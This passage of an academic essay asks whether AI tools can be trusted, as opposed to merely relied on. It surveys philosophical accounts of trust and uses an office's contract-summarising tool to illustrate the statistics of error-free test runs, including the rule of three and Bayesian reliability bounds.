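One objection to Nguyen is that trust in an object is really trust in the people who made it. He attributes a version of this view to the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, in which a person whose phone fails feels betrayed by the manufacturer. Nguyen points out that the ground has no manufacturer. Even when there is one, a climber looking at an old rope wants to know whether that rope will still hold after all its falls and abuse, and can't learn this from the manufacturer's good intentions.

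The old rope shows that there are two questions here, but an AI tool is harder to separate from its maker than a rope is. A climber can feel her rope for damage. The office cannot inspect the model inside its contract tool, and the vendor could replace that model overnight without telling anyone. Nguyen himself warns that Google could change how its search engine works without its users knowing. Like the climber, the office has to ask about the particular tool it is using, but it needs the vendor's help to find out whether that tool is still the same.

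In *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026) extend trust to artefacts by analogy, but treat it as a property of a network in which people still play a fundamental part. Nguyen's shopping list fits that description. When he trusts the list, he says, he is also trusting his past self, his spouse, the software and the couple's routine for keeping the list up to date.

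### Whether the word should cover objects

Nguyen argues that people already trust objects. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, asks whether it is a good idea to use the concept that way. He treats this as a choice about design, like the astronomers' decision in 2006 to adopt a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. He proposes four tests for a concept of trust:

- It should separate trust from mere reliance.
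- It should explain how trust can be rational and how it helps people cooperate.
- It should account for what people feel when trust fails.
- It should make sense of distrust, which is more than an absence of trust.

On the first test, each side handles some cases badly. If trust is unquestioning reliance, the neighbours who used Kant as a clock trusted him once they stopped checking, whether or not he had promised them anything. But an account that covers only people can't distinguish using a navigation app warily from following it without a thought. On the second test, the interpersonal accounts explain cooperation well, because people respond to being counted on. Nguyen's supporters can say that people also couldn't coordinate if they never stopped checking on one another.

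Viehoff thinks that defenders of interpersonal trust exaggerate when they say that failed trust leads to betrayal. If a student he trusted to attend an online meeting doesn't turn up, he is slightly annoyed, while a violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels something closer to horror. He suggests that all failures of trust involve the sudden reversal of a reasonable expectation. Objects can cause that, but it is a much easier test to pass than betrayal. Kant's neighbours would also have been surprised if he had slept in, but Baier's point was that they would have had no complaint.

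Both sides can also explain distrust, Hawley in terms of commitments and Nguyen in terms of persistent questioning. Viehoff finds that neither side clearly does better on any of the four tests, as long as everyone knows which concept they are using.

Ryan and Al worry that talk of trusting AI will mislead people. Viehoff doubts that this happens much, citing a study by Malle and Ullman as evidence that people who think AI can be trustworthy are no more likely to hold it fully morally responsible. He also argues that if machines are not the kind of thing people can trust, people can't distrust them either, only decline to rely on them. He thinks it matters more that people can distrust technology that large companies more or less force on them than that some people will trust it too easily. But he acknowledges that this is partly an empirical guess, and he reaches no final verdict. He has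 some sympathy for a compromise by the philosopher Philip Nickel, in which a doctor can trust a diagnostic system by giving it discretion and expecting it to serve its purpose, while any blame goes to its designers.

*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) supports Viehoff's view of distrust with cases in which people have good reason to distrust a system even though it fulfils its specified technical purpose. In one case, software used in the US criminal justice system gave Black people unjustifiably high risk scores. A defendant whose score goes before a judge isn't relying on the software and can't opt out of it, so telling her not to rely on it wouldn't help. "Distrust" describes her attitude better. It might be more useful still for her to say that the scores are unfair, because that tells the judge what is wrong with them. The office, unlike the defendant, can stop using its tool.

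### Trustworthiness from values or from function

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, also begin with what the concept is for, but they conclude that trust in AI and trust in people are distinct concepts with a common core. They are answering Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European expert group whose guidelines Ryan criticised. Metzinger called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". No current AI system can be trustworthy if that requires goodwill or moral obligations, and the word adds nothing to "reliable" if it requires only good performance.

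To find a use for the word "trustworthy", Zanotti and his co-authors look at the expert group's guidelines. The group started from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and turned them into seven practical requirements, only one of which includes accuracy. Zanotti and his co-authors propose calling an AI system trustworthy if it is reliable and its design and use also respect values of this kind.

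The main example is software that detects skin cancer from images. In tests, such systems have matched and often outperformed humans. But some of them do significantly worse on dark skin, and their workings are so opaque that when a diagnosis is wrong, it is hard to say how the system reached it or who is responsible.

Reliability already covers the failure on dark skin, because a system that misses more cancers on dark skin is less reliable for those patients. An overall accuracy figure hides this difference. Other values go beyond reliability. Suppose the contract tool got every date right, but the vendor used the office's confidential contracts to train its next model. The tool would be reliable but would still fall short of the guidelines' privacy requirement.

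Zanotti and colleagues think that trust in people and trust in AI share three elements: reliability, something beyond reliability, and a person who is vulnerable if things go wrong. They imagine climbing a rickety ladder while a colleague, Jessie, holds it. Jessie might let go, but has a moral obligation not to do so on purpose, which gives the climber some assurance. They say the values built into an AI system can give similar assurance. The comparison is loose, though, because even a fair and transparent system has no obligations. Any obligation belongs to the people who built the system and monitor it, which brings the proposal closer to Ryan's view than the paper's title suggests.

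*Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024), by three of the same authors, offers a second answer. It argues that the objection to trusting AI depends on two assumptions, one about how trustworthy AI relates to trust between people and one about whether talk of trust in AI is literal, and that dropping either is enough to answer the objection. So someone who dislikes the idea of two concepts can treat "trustworthy AI" as a metaphor and still use the term to pick out systems that are reliable, fair and open to inspection.

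A list of values doesn't explain why those values belong on it. Simion and Kelp (2023) avoid this problem by starting from what a thing is for. As Kara summarises their view, an AI system is trustworthy if it reliably fulfils its intended function within ethically acceptable limits. A thing without a mind can have a function, and the function sets a standard for it. A smoke alarm ought to sound when there is smoke, even though it cannot make promises, and it ought to be loud because a quiet one would not wake anybody. In the same way, the contract tool ought to flag a clause it cannot interpret, because the staff use its summaries instead of the contracts.

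Judging a system by its function is difficult because the people who decide what it is for may not be the people who have to trust it. If a company intends its video recommendations to keep people watching for as long as possible, recommendations that do so fulfil their function, and only the ethical limits can stop them from counting as trustworthy. Those limits then need a defence, as the list of values did. The appeal to function is more helpful when people put a tool to a new use. If the vendor built the contract tool for supply contracts in English and the office gives it a lease in German, a bad summary is little evidence of how well the tool does the job it was built for, and a good record on supply contracts gives little reason to trust it with the lease.

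### Whether trust can suit a tool that needs watching

*Caveat Usor* (2023) uses the term "trust enthusiasts" for people who say that developers should build trustworthy AI and that everyone can and should then trust it. Zanotti, writing alone in 2025, rejected the second claim. *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted*, a page about his paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI, reproduces an abstract with three arguments. The first is that trust depends on many things that have little to do with how trustworthy a system is. The second is that some common ways of encouraging trust are ethically questionable. The third is that trust may lead people to rely on AI systems without monitoring them, though the risks are considerable and often largely unknown.

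The third argument is especially awkward for Nguyen because he defines trust as not questioning, while most accounts treat reduced monitoring as something that may follow from trust. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò give a similar account of trust in medical AI. A physician first relies on a system while revising her opinion of it as results come in, and she trusts it once she relies on it without seeking more information about what it can do. The office's staff made this change when they stopped comparing summaries with contracts.

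The conflict can be put as a short argument:

1. To trust a tool with a task is not to question whether it will get particular cases right.
2. To monitor a tool is to find out whether it got particular cases right.
3. Some tools make mistakes that matter and that nobody will notice without monitoring.
4. So people should not trust those tools, in Nguyen's sense.

A defender can start with the first premise. Nguyen describes a memory researcher, Esi, who studies how memory goes wrong and admits that hers can too. She still trusts her memory, since she acts on what she remembers about breakfast or the time of a doctor's appointment. A person can therefore question a source in general while accepting what it provides in each case. The office manager could study published error rates for contract tools and keep using the summaries without hesitation.

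But general doubts like Esi's never catch a particular mistake, because someone has to open the particular contract to do that. The defender can point out that Nguyen allows occasional questioning, as with the friend who knows about films. That exception requires a reason to suspect the particular claim, though, and a wrong notice period in a fluent summary gives none. A walker knows at once when the ground gives way, but the office may not find out that a summary is wrong until it has missed the deadline.

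A better answer is that checking and trusting can happen at different times. A climber can inspect her rope before she leaves the ground and then stop thinking about it on the wall, where worry would make her climb worse. Nguyen's account allows this, since he says that people may question a thing thoroughly before they come to trust it. The answer works well for a rope, which changes little during a climb, but less well for a tool that handles a different contract each time and that the vendor may update, because an inspection doesn't cover later versions.

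Some people can also check a tool while others trust it. At a climbing gym, staff inspect the ropes on a schedule so that the customers don't have to. The office could likewise have one person compare a random sample of summaries with the contracts each week, while everyone else works from the summaries. Random sampling would keep the checks from depending on anyone feeling doubtful. The checker would not be trusting the tool, at least while she checked it, but her colleagues could be.

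*When Monitoring Facilitates Trust* (Gordon 2022) challenges the common assumption that monitoring and trust are in tension. A familiar example supports the assumption: when parents watch their babysitter on a video feed, most people's first reaction is that the parents don't trust the babysitter. Viehoff reports that Gordon also describes people who seem to trust someone while monitoring them. If she is right, Zanotti's third argument doesn't count against trust in general, but Nguyen's definition has a problem, because these people still question the person they trust. Nguyen could reply that their trust is interpersonal. That reply wouldn't help with a tool, because nobody can trust a tool in that way if the arguments from agency are right.

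Unquestioning trust can therefore be appropriate for a tool that needs monitoring, but only if the monitoring doesn't depend on the doubts of the people who trust it. If the tool's only user is also the only person monitoring it, Zanotti's argument succeeds, and that user should rely on the tool as Nguyen relies on the muddy field. This takes more effort, and for some tasks the tool won't be worth that effort.

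### What it means for a thing to earn trust

A new colleague who wants the office's trust does careful work and keeps her promises. If all goes well, she comes to deserve that trust and wins it. A tool wants nothing, so it cannot earn trust by trying to be worthy of it. It can still deserve trust and win it, but it can do one without the other more easily than a colleague can.

Deserving trust means being trustworthy, and an object gets no moral credit for it. A tool may deserve trust with a certain task before anyone has used it, because its error rate on that task is low.

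Winning trust is a change in people, and Ilgner's practice falls show that it can happen without the trusted object becoming more reliable. His climbers already have good evidence that the rope will hold, and the repeated falls add only boredom. Each fall also wears the rope a little, so the climbers' trust grows while the rope gets weaker, though modern ropes are strong enough that this matters little in practice. The 160 unchecked summaries may have affected the office staff in the same way. Each one looked sensible, nothing bad followed, and people stopped wondering whether they were right. The effect on the staff would have been the same if ten of them had contained a wrong date that nobody had yet noticed.

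A company can also try to win trust for its product directly. Kara complains that people ask how to make users want to trust a system instead of whether they should, which makes trust a user experience problem. OwnYourAI gives human-like features as an example. Suppose the vendor tested two layouts for its summaries and kept the one that customers found more convincing. Customers would then trust the tool more, even though it hadn't tried to do anything and its error rate hadn't changed.

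A mindless thing can still earn trust, in a sensible meaning of the word. A tool has earned someone's trust if it deserves that trust and the person gives it because of evidence that it does. Both parts are necessary, so a tool that someone trusts on an untested hunch hasn't earned that trust, even if the hunch turns out to be right. The tool doesn't have to try to earn trust, but somebody has to check its work. In the office, the 160 unchecked summaries may have helped the tool win trust, but only the 40 checked ones can help it earn trust.

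## The view that reliable performance is enough

Nguyen's account explains what it is to stop questioning a tool, but not how accurate the tool has to be before people should stop questioning it. Other writers think performance is what matters. In their view, people's attitude toward a system should match how well it does its job, whether they call that attitude trust, reliance or confidence.

On this view, minds matter only if they affect performance. If a tool that understood contracts made fewer mistakes than one that didn't, the office would have reason to prefer it, but only because it made fewer mistakes. Someone who holds this view can agree with Ryan that the contract tool owes nobody anything, while denying that this has any bearing on whether to open contract 201.

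### What trust should respond to

The most influential version comes from engineering. Lee and See identify three kinds of information on which people base their trust in a machine:

- Performance is what the machine does and has done. For example, the contract tool got 99 of the last 100 renewal dates right.
- Process is how the machine works, and whether that method suits the situation. The staff might learn that the tool works out a notice deadline from the start date and any amendments, and doesn't just copy the first date it finds.
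- Purpose is why the designers built the machine, and whether people are using it for that. The lease in German, for example, fell outside the contract tool's purpose.

Process and purpose help people predict performance, even though they seem to go beyond it. The staff have no results for contracts they haven't yet received, but if they know how the tool calculates deadlines, they can guess which of those contracts will cause trouble.

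Purpose is the hardest of the three to carry over from people to machines. Between people, it includes loyalty and benevolence, which Lee and See regard as the most central elements of trust. They accept that automation has no intentions of its own, but say it embodies its designers' intentions. This part of their account therefore depends on the designers' minds, as Ryan's does.

Lee and See also report that trust is less fragile when it has several bases than when it has one. An employee who trusts the tool only because it has never been wrong may stop using it after one wrong date. A colleague who knows that it is less accurate on faint scans can attribute the error to the scan and continue to trust the tool with typed contracts.

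Trust can fail to match a tool's capabilities in more than one way. Suppose a tool gets the renewal date right in 99% of typed contracts, 90% of scanned ones and 60% of those with handwritten amendments. If an office has equal numbers of each, the tool's overall accuracy is 83%. An employee who gives every date an 83% chance of being right is well calibrated on average, but her trust has no resolution because it doesn't change with the tool's accuracy. She will check too many typed contracts and too few with handwritten amendments. Her colleague expects the tool to be right 70%, 60% and 30% of the time on the three types. His trust has good resolution, since it falls as the tool gets worse, but it is poorly calibrated because each estimate is about thirty points too low.

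Someone who stops believing the tool's dates because it got a liability limit wrong lacks functional specificity. Lee and See add temporal specificity, which is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time. If the vendor replaces the model on Monday, an employee with high temporal specificity will be more careful that afternoon.

### Trust that is right by luck

Trust can match performance by accident. Suppose an employee trusts the dates in the tool's summaries because the summaries look professional. The dates are correct 99% of the time, so her level of trust is about right. But if the vendor switched to a worse model and kept the layout, she would trust the dates just as much.

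Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust like hers unwarranted. They hold that trust in a system is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness caused it. By trustworthiness they mean its ability to do a stated task, such as getting dates right. Their example is a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together, because a well-funded developer can afford both, but the interface doesn't make the predictions accurate.

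This condition is close to the idea that a tool earns trust only when people trust it because of evidence. To test how much trust is warranted in this sense, researchers measure how much people trust a system, change how well it works, and measure their trust again. A larger change in trust means that more of the original trust was warranted. The office could try this by secretly putting wrong dates into some of the summaries for a week, preferably summaries that no one needs for a decision.

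Jacovi and colleagues' formal definition requires only that some change in the system's ability could, in theory, alter the user's trust. Almost anyone would stop trusting a tool that began to produce gibberish, so nearly all trust would meet this definition. The test is more informative if researchers make a change that matters in practice but is easy to overlook, such as a fall in accuracy from 99% to 90%.

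Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust in a system. One is its reasoning, if users can follow it and it matches their idea of good reasoning, as when a doctor cites respectable studies. The other is its behaviour, as when a doctor has a long history of correct diagnoses. Trust based on behaviour is trust in the way someone evaluated the system. If the office tested its tool only on typed contracts, good results give the office little reason to trust the tool with scans.

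They also show that overall accuracy can be a poor guide to usefulness. Two tools might each get half of all notice periods right, but one makes errors with no clear pattern, while the other succeeds with every typed contract and fails with every scanned one. Once the staff know this, they can rely on the second tool for typed contracts, but the first is still useless to them.

### Reliable processes that nobody can follow

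Neither the office nor the vendor can trace every step a large model takes to reach a date. If they had to do so before believing the date, no record of reliable performance would be enough.

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) discusses the same problem in computer simulations. It starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's notion of epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to someone who doesn't know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. A mathematician can often check a proof line by line, but no human has the time or memory to do this for a large simulation. If justified belief in a result required such a check, nobody could justifiably believe a weather forecast.

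Their solution adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. People justifiably believe that there is a cup in front of them without knowing how their eyes and brain produced that belief. Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism, and they name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. For a simulation of river floods, these might work as follows:

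- For verification and validation, engineers check that the program solves its equations correctly and compare its results with measured floods.
- For robustness analysis, they vary uncertain assumptions, such as how much water the soil absorbs, and see whether the results hold.
- They look at the history of success and failure when people have used the same methods before.
- Experts on rivers judge whether the model suits this one.

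Only the third of these is a track record in the ordinary sense. So computational reliabilism requires more than a tally of past successes, although it lets people believe a result whose steps they can't follow. The office's 40 checked summaries would provide only part of the evidence needed.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) applies the approach to algorithms more generally and defends it against an objection from Humphreys. Suppose a face-recognition system with an excellent record of identifying suspects places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. This one error barely changes the system's success rate, but Humphreys thinks an error this serious can still be a reason to stop calling the system reliable.

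Durán also discusses the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996. Engineers had reused navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, the software tried to store a figure for horizontal velocity that was too large for the space available. The rocket went off course, began to break up and destroyed itself.

Durán replies that such errors occur when an indicator of reliability is missing, incorrect or inadequate. He says formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, would have caught the fault on Ariane 5. His reply is convincing for the rocket, whose software had been reliable on a different vehicle. It is less convincing for face recognition, because a system could pass every reasonable check and still misidentify one person in 100,000.

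A simpler reply is to separate how often errors happen from how much they cost. Suppose the contract tool gets one renewal date in 100 wrong, and each mistake costs the office £200. Not checking the dates costs £2 per contract on average. Suppose it also gets one liability limit in 1,000 wrong, and each mistake costs £500,000. Not checking the limits costs £500 per contract on average. Humphreys is right that counting errors isn't enough, but a severe error gives people a reason to check more even if it hardly changes their estimate of how often the tool is wrong.

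### Reliability without moral trust

Ryan thinks people can rely on AI but can't trust it. Dorsch and Deroy agree in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (2024), and add that people who use AI to make decisions wouldn't benefit from being able to trust it morally.

Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which child welfare staff in the United States use when someone reports that a child is being mistreated. The tool combines hundreds of pieces of data into a score that predicts how likely child welfare services are to be involved in the case in the long term. An investigation is mandatory above a certain score, and otherwise a staff member called a screener decides whether to investigate.

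The screener needs to follow the score when it is accurate and depart from it when it isn't. To test whether a moral tool would make that easier, Dorsch and Deroy imagine replacing the tool with a morally perfect human. This person would sincerely want to protect the child, but that wouldn't show which facts in a file predict harm. Knowing the tool's emotions wouldn't help much either. If the tool reported that fear lay behind a score of 15 out of 20, the screener would still have to find out what there was to be afraid of. Knowing that a parent had recently faced drug charges would be more useful, and a tool can provide that information without any moral motive.

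Besides giving a score, however, a conscientious colleague might volunteer that she is unsure about a case, or that the calls all come from one side of a custody dispute. The screening tool tends to raise its score as reports accumulate, even when two separated parents keep reporting each other out of spite. Dorsch and Deroy answer that the tool should give a second figure showing how reliable its score is. A screener would treat a score of 18 very differently if the tool reported 20% confidence rather than 80%.

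That is a reasonable proposal, but Dorsch and Deroy confuse two kinds of figure. They describe the F1 score as the model's confidence in a particular classification. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the cases flagged by the model that really were positive, and R is the share of the positive cases that it flagged. Developers calculate it over a whole set of test cases, so it is the same for every new child, and the screener can't use it to decide which scores to doubt. The screener could use a separate probability for each case, if it was well calibrated. Dorsch and Deroy point out that the statistical method behind the screening tool can supply such probabilities.

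Dorsch and Deroy allow that moral trust is useful when someone has no record of performance. Suppose you ask your partner, who has never cut anyone's hair, to cut yours. You know that they care how you would feel about a careless job, and that gives you a reason to trust them. Dorsch and Deroy think the tools they discuss needn't lack a record, because developers train and test them on cases whose answers are known.

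Their argument therefore applies only to tools of that kind, which excludes many current uses of AI. An employee who asks a general-purpose chatbot which of three settlement offers to accept probably has no test results for that task. Even the screening tool fits the argument less well than it seems to, because its score predicts what child welfare services will do, not whether the child is in danger.

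### Trust as a saving in checks

Dorsch and Deroy want people to stop using the word "trust" when they mean reliance. Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the word but treats trust as a property of reliance rather than as reliance plus something extra. All reliance has this property to some degree, as all moving cars have a speed. On his view, the less people monitor a system while they rely on it, the more they trust it.

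He illustrates this with Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for signs of COVID-19 in X-rays. Ferrario thinks that people want three things when they rely on AI:

- They want their reliance to be appropriate. Bob should follow the system when it is right and his own judgement when it is wrong.
- They want it to be efficient. Bob reads the system's documentation, interrupts colleagues for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. His colleagues make equally good decisions with far less effort, so they trust the system more than he does.
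- They want it to be calibrated. Bob should rely on the system because of what it can really do, and not because of, say, a persuasive salesman.

Monitoring is only part of the measure of trust. Ferrario, building on earlier work with Loi and Viganò, says that trust also rises with the gain a person expects from relying on the system, which depends on their confidence in it. If a hospital requires Bob to carry out certain checks, he can therefore come to trust the system more as his confidence grows, even though he isn't allowed to check any less.

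The account handles tools that need watching better than Nguyen's does. If trust is a matter of degree, the office can trust the contract tool a good deal and still check some summaries. The account also explains the value of trust without mentioning goodwill. Trust is worth having because it saves time, as long as the decisions stay good.

But that condition is hard to verify. Ferrario acknowledges that Bob usually can't tell whether a prediction is correct when he has to act on it, because if he could, he wouldn't need the system. A colleague who skips the checks because she knows when the system fails and one who skips them out of laziness both count as trusting it highly. To tell them apart, the hospital has to find out later which patients had the disease.

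### Counting crashes

The performance view fits driverless taxis better than almost any other use of AI. Passengers want to arrive unhurt, crashes are usually easy to recognise, and the cars can be compared with human drivers on the same streets. Passengers don't need to know whether the car understands what a pedestrian is, as long as it avoids hitting pedestrians.

Suppose a company's driverless taxis travel 50 million miles and have 20 crashes in which someone is hurt. If human drivers would have had 100 such crashes over the same distance on the same streets, the taxis have had 80% fewer. Passengers who want to arrive unhurt then have a good reason to prefer the taxis.

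Such a comparison would still have limits. The human figure would be partly an estimate, because people don't report every minor crash to the police. If the company did the counting, it would have an interest in the result. Deaths are also much rarer than injuries, so a distance long enough to compare injuries may be too short to compare deaths. Even a very long record would come from particular cities and versions of the software, so it would be weaker evidence about a new city with heavy snow.

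A crash count also leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. A taxi that drives past a stopped school bus while children are getting off, without hitting any of them, adds nothing to the total. Judging a fleet by its crash count also means assuming that passengers want safety above all. In Tavani's story about the robot chauffeur, he wanted the car to run a red light to get his wife to hospital, so a fleet with a perfect safety record would have served him badly that night.

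### When nobody can say what the right answer is

Benk and Sokol base a general objection on cases where the goal isn't settled. In one, a hiker rightly believed the tool about which path was shorter but was still injured in a storm.

They argue that calibration requires a known right answer, a standard of correctness that stays the same while people use the tool, and people who already know their options and goals. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or called someone with more experience, but asking only whether to trust the tool's choice of path leaves out all of these options.

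A stable standard matters most for tools that people use every day. Suppose the office starts asking its tool which suppliers to keep, and the answers focus on price. After a year, the staff may also judge suppliers mainly by price. They would then find the tool's advice excellent, partly because it had changed what they were looking for.

One reply is that calibration only needs a better formalisation. Benk and Sokol discuss the version by Guo and colleagues, who use statistical decision theory to define how much a person should rely on a system. The method assigns a value to each outcome and a probability to each possibility, then compares what people do with what an ideally rational person would do given the same information.

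A made-up calculation shows how the formal method could help the hiker. Suppose the left path takes two hours and the right path three. He thinks a serious fall would be as bad as 100 extra hours of walking, and puts the chance of one at 2% on the left and 0.5% on the right. The expected total, counting the risk of a fall as extra hours, is then 2 + 0.02 × 100 = 4 hours on the left and 3 + 0.005 × 100 = 3.5 hours on the right. He should go right, even though the tool was correct about the distances, because he also needed to ask about the risk of a fall.

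Benk and Sokol answer that the method works only because someone has already done the hard work of defining the problem. Decision theorists call a problem a small world if people can list its possible states and outcomes, and a large world if they can't. Guo and colleagues assume known values and an ideal benchmark, which exist only in small worlds. In the calculation above, the hiker had to realize he might fall, decide how bad a fall would be and guess how likely it was before he could choose by simple arithmetic. The calculation still left out turning back, because nobody had listed it as an option.

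This answer is right about what the calculation leaves out, but it undermines less of the performance view than it may seem to. Benk and Sokol themselves say that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and getting renewal dates right is one. Even in a large world, parts of the problem often have answers that someone can check. The office can measure whether the tool has its suppliers' prices and delivery times right, even though it can't measure whether the tool is right about which suppliers to keep.

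The objection also doesn't show that an adviser needs a mind, because a human guide at the fork wouldn't know the right answer either. A good guide might ask why the hiker had come out that day, notice his thin jacket and suggest going home, but a chatbot can ask about plans and clothing too. When nobody has a record to go on, it helps to know that the adviser cares how things turn out for you. This is why you might let an untrained partner cut your hair, and the reason for preferring the guide is similar. If AI tools care about nothing, the office has no such assurance when it asks its tool which suppliers to keep, and can only check the facts the tool gives and judge the argument for itself.

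## How much a run of good results proves

Staff at the office compared 40 of the contract tool's summaries with the contracts and found them all correct. The tool may still make mistakes, since even a tool that got one summary in 100 wrong would pass all 40 checks about two times in three. But 40 correct summaries do make a high error rate unlikely.

### The rule of three

Suppose the tool gets each summary wrong with probability p. Then it gets one summary right with probability 1 − p, and n in a row right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

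(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three".

Staff checked 40 of the 200 summaries and found no errors, so the limit is 3/40, or 7.5%. Solving the equation exactly gives 7.2%. If they had checked all 200 and found no errors, the limit would be 3/200, or 1.5%.

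Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who had done 60 operations without a complication could still have a complication rate of 5%.

These limits hold at 95% confidence, which means that if the tool's error rate were above 7.2%, a run of 40 checks would come out clean less than one time in 20. The true rate may be far lower than 7.2%, so the limit isn't an estimate of how often the tool gets summaries wrong.

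The limit rises if the checker misses errors. A checker who spots only half of them will find errors at a rate of p/2, so the equation becomes (1 − p/2)⁴⁰ = 0.05, and p is about 14%.

Even so, 40 checks are enough to expose a really bad tool. If it got one summary in five wrong, the chance of 40 clean checks would be 0.8⁴⁰, or about one in 7,500.

### What to expect next

The rule of three gives an upper limit, but the office manager may also want to know how many errors to expect. Bayesian statistics can provide an estimate. The method starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible error rate before anyone sees the results. It then gives more weight to the rates that make the actual results likely.

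The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean checks, each rate p has a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the next m summaries are all correct is the integral of (1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of (1 − p)ⁿ over the same range, which equals (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one error is the remainder, m/(n + m + 1). Setting m = 1 gives the expected error rate, 1/(n + 2).

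After 200 clean checks, the expected error rate would be 1/202, or about 0.5%, but the chance of at least one error in the next 100 summaries would still be 100/301, or 33%. After 40 clean checks, those figures would be 2.4% and 71%.

The same formula applies to the 160 unchecked summaries already in the files. If the 40 checked summaries were a fair sample, there is about an 80% chance (160/201) that at least one of the 160 contains an error, and the expected number with errors is nearly four.

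*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports a similar result for software that runs continuously. Someone who starts with no relevant beliefs and sees a program run for a certain time without failing should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing. Civil aircraft often have to meet a standard of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This person would have to watch the software run for a billion hours without failure before giving it even a 50% chance of running another billion without one.

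### Why the starting belief matters

A uniform prior gives a 50% chance that the tool gets most of its summaries wrong, which few people would believe about a product on sale. Statisticians use other priors that are also meant to be neutral, and these can give different answers. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, halves the expected error rate after 40 clean checks, from 2.4% to 1.2%.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, recommend using what people already know. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and a prior based on that figure gives an expected risk of 0.022%.

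They also show that a cautious figure can be misleading. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Because the disorder was very rare, the chance that she had it depended heavily on how often the test gave false alarms. Using the rule of three's upper limit for false alarms, that chance was about 2%. The expected rate from a prior based on expert advice was lower and gave a chance of about 5%, so assuming the worst about the test made the baby's risk look smaller.

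But an informed prior needs evidence behind it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that people who test software for 1,000 hours and then conclude that it will probably run for a million must have more or less believed that before they started. Likewise, if the office checked 40 summaries and then accepted the vendor's claim of one error in 10,000, it would be relying mostly on what it already believed.

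In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the few prior beliefs she can defend, then calculates the worst prediction that any prior consistent with them could give. Suppose the vendor's published tests make the office manager 90% sure that the tool gets at most one summary in 1,000 wrong, but she has no view on how high the error rate might be otherwise. After 40 clean checks, her worst case is a 14% chance of at least one error in the next 100 summaries.

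The prior behind that figure assigns a 90% probability to an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 and a 10% probability to a rate of about 14 in 1,000. A tool with the higher rate would pass 40 checks without an error more often than not, but would probably make an error in the next 100. The possibility of a much worse tool would affect the prediction less, because such a tool would probably have made an error in the first 40 checks.

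If the checks had found even one error, she could no longer guarantee any chance of getting 100 results without an error. She has set no limit on how bad the tool might be if it isn't good, so in the worst case it would be almost always wrong.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how much difference this caution makes. Someone with a uniform prior needs to see a program handle 4,602 requests without failure to be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The required number of requests rose to 46,861. So most of the apparent strength of the shorter record came from the exact shape of the prior, which an assessor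 might not be able to defend.

### How the evidence needed grows

The office needs ten times as many error-free checks to support an error rate ten times lower. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reproduces the figures in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems. At 95% confidence, supporting a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, and supporting a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If comparing a summary with its contract takes 20 minutes, the checks would take 1,000 hours for the first rate and 10,000 for the second.

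One error raises the requirement for one in 1,000 from about 3,000 cases to about 4,700. An office that reports each error to the vendor, waits for a fix and starts counting again from zero will eventually get its clean run, even if no fix ever works. A tool that gets 2% of summaries wrong has less than a 2% chance of passing 200 checks in a row, but with restarts it will eventually do so, after about 2,800 checks on average. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, who found it more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing.

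Developers of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) have a similar problem when they keep testing until the results look good enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit on the chance that the next session will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The limit stays valid however often the developer looks at the results, so a developer who has dealt with the known kinds of failure can use it to decide when to stop testing.

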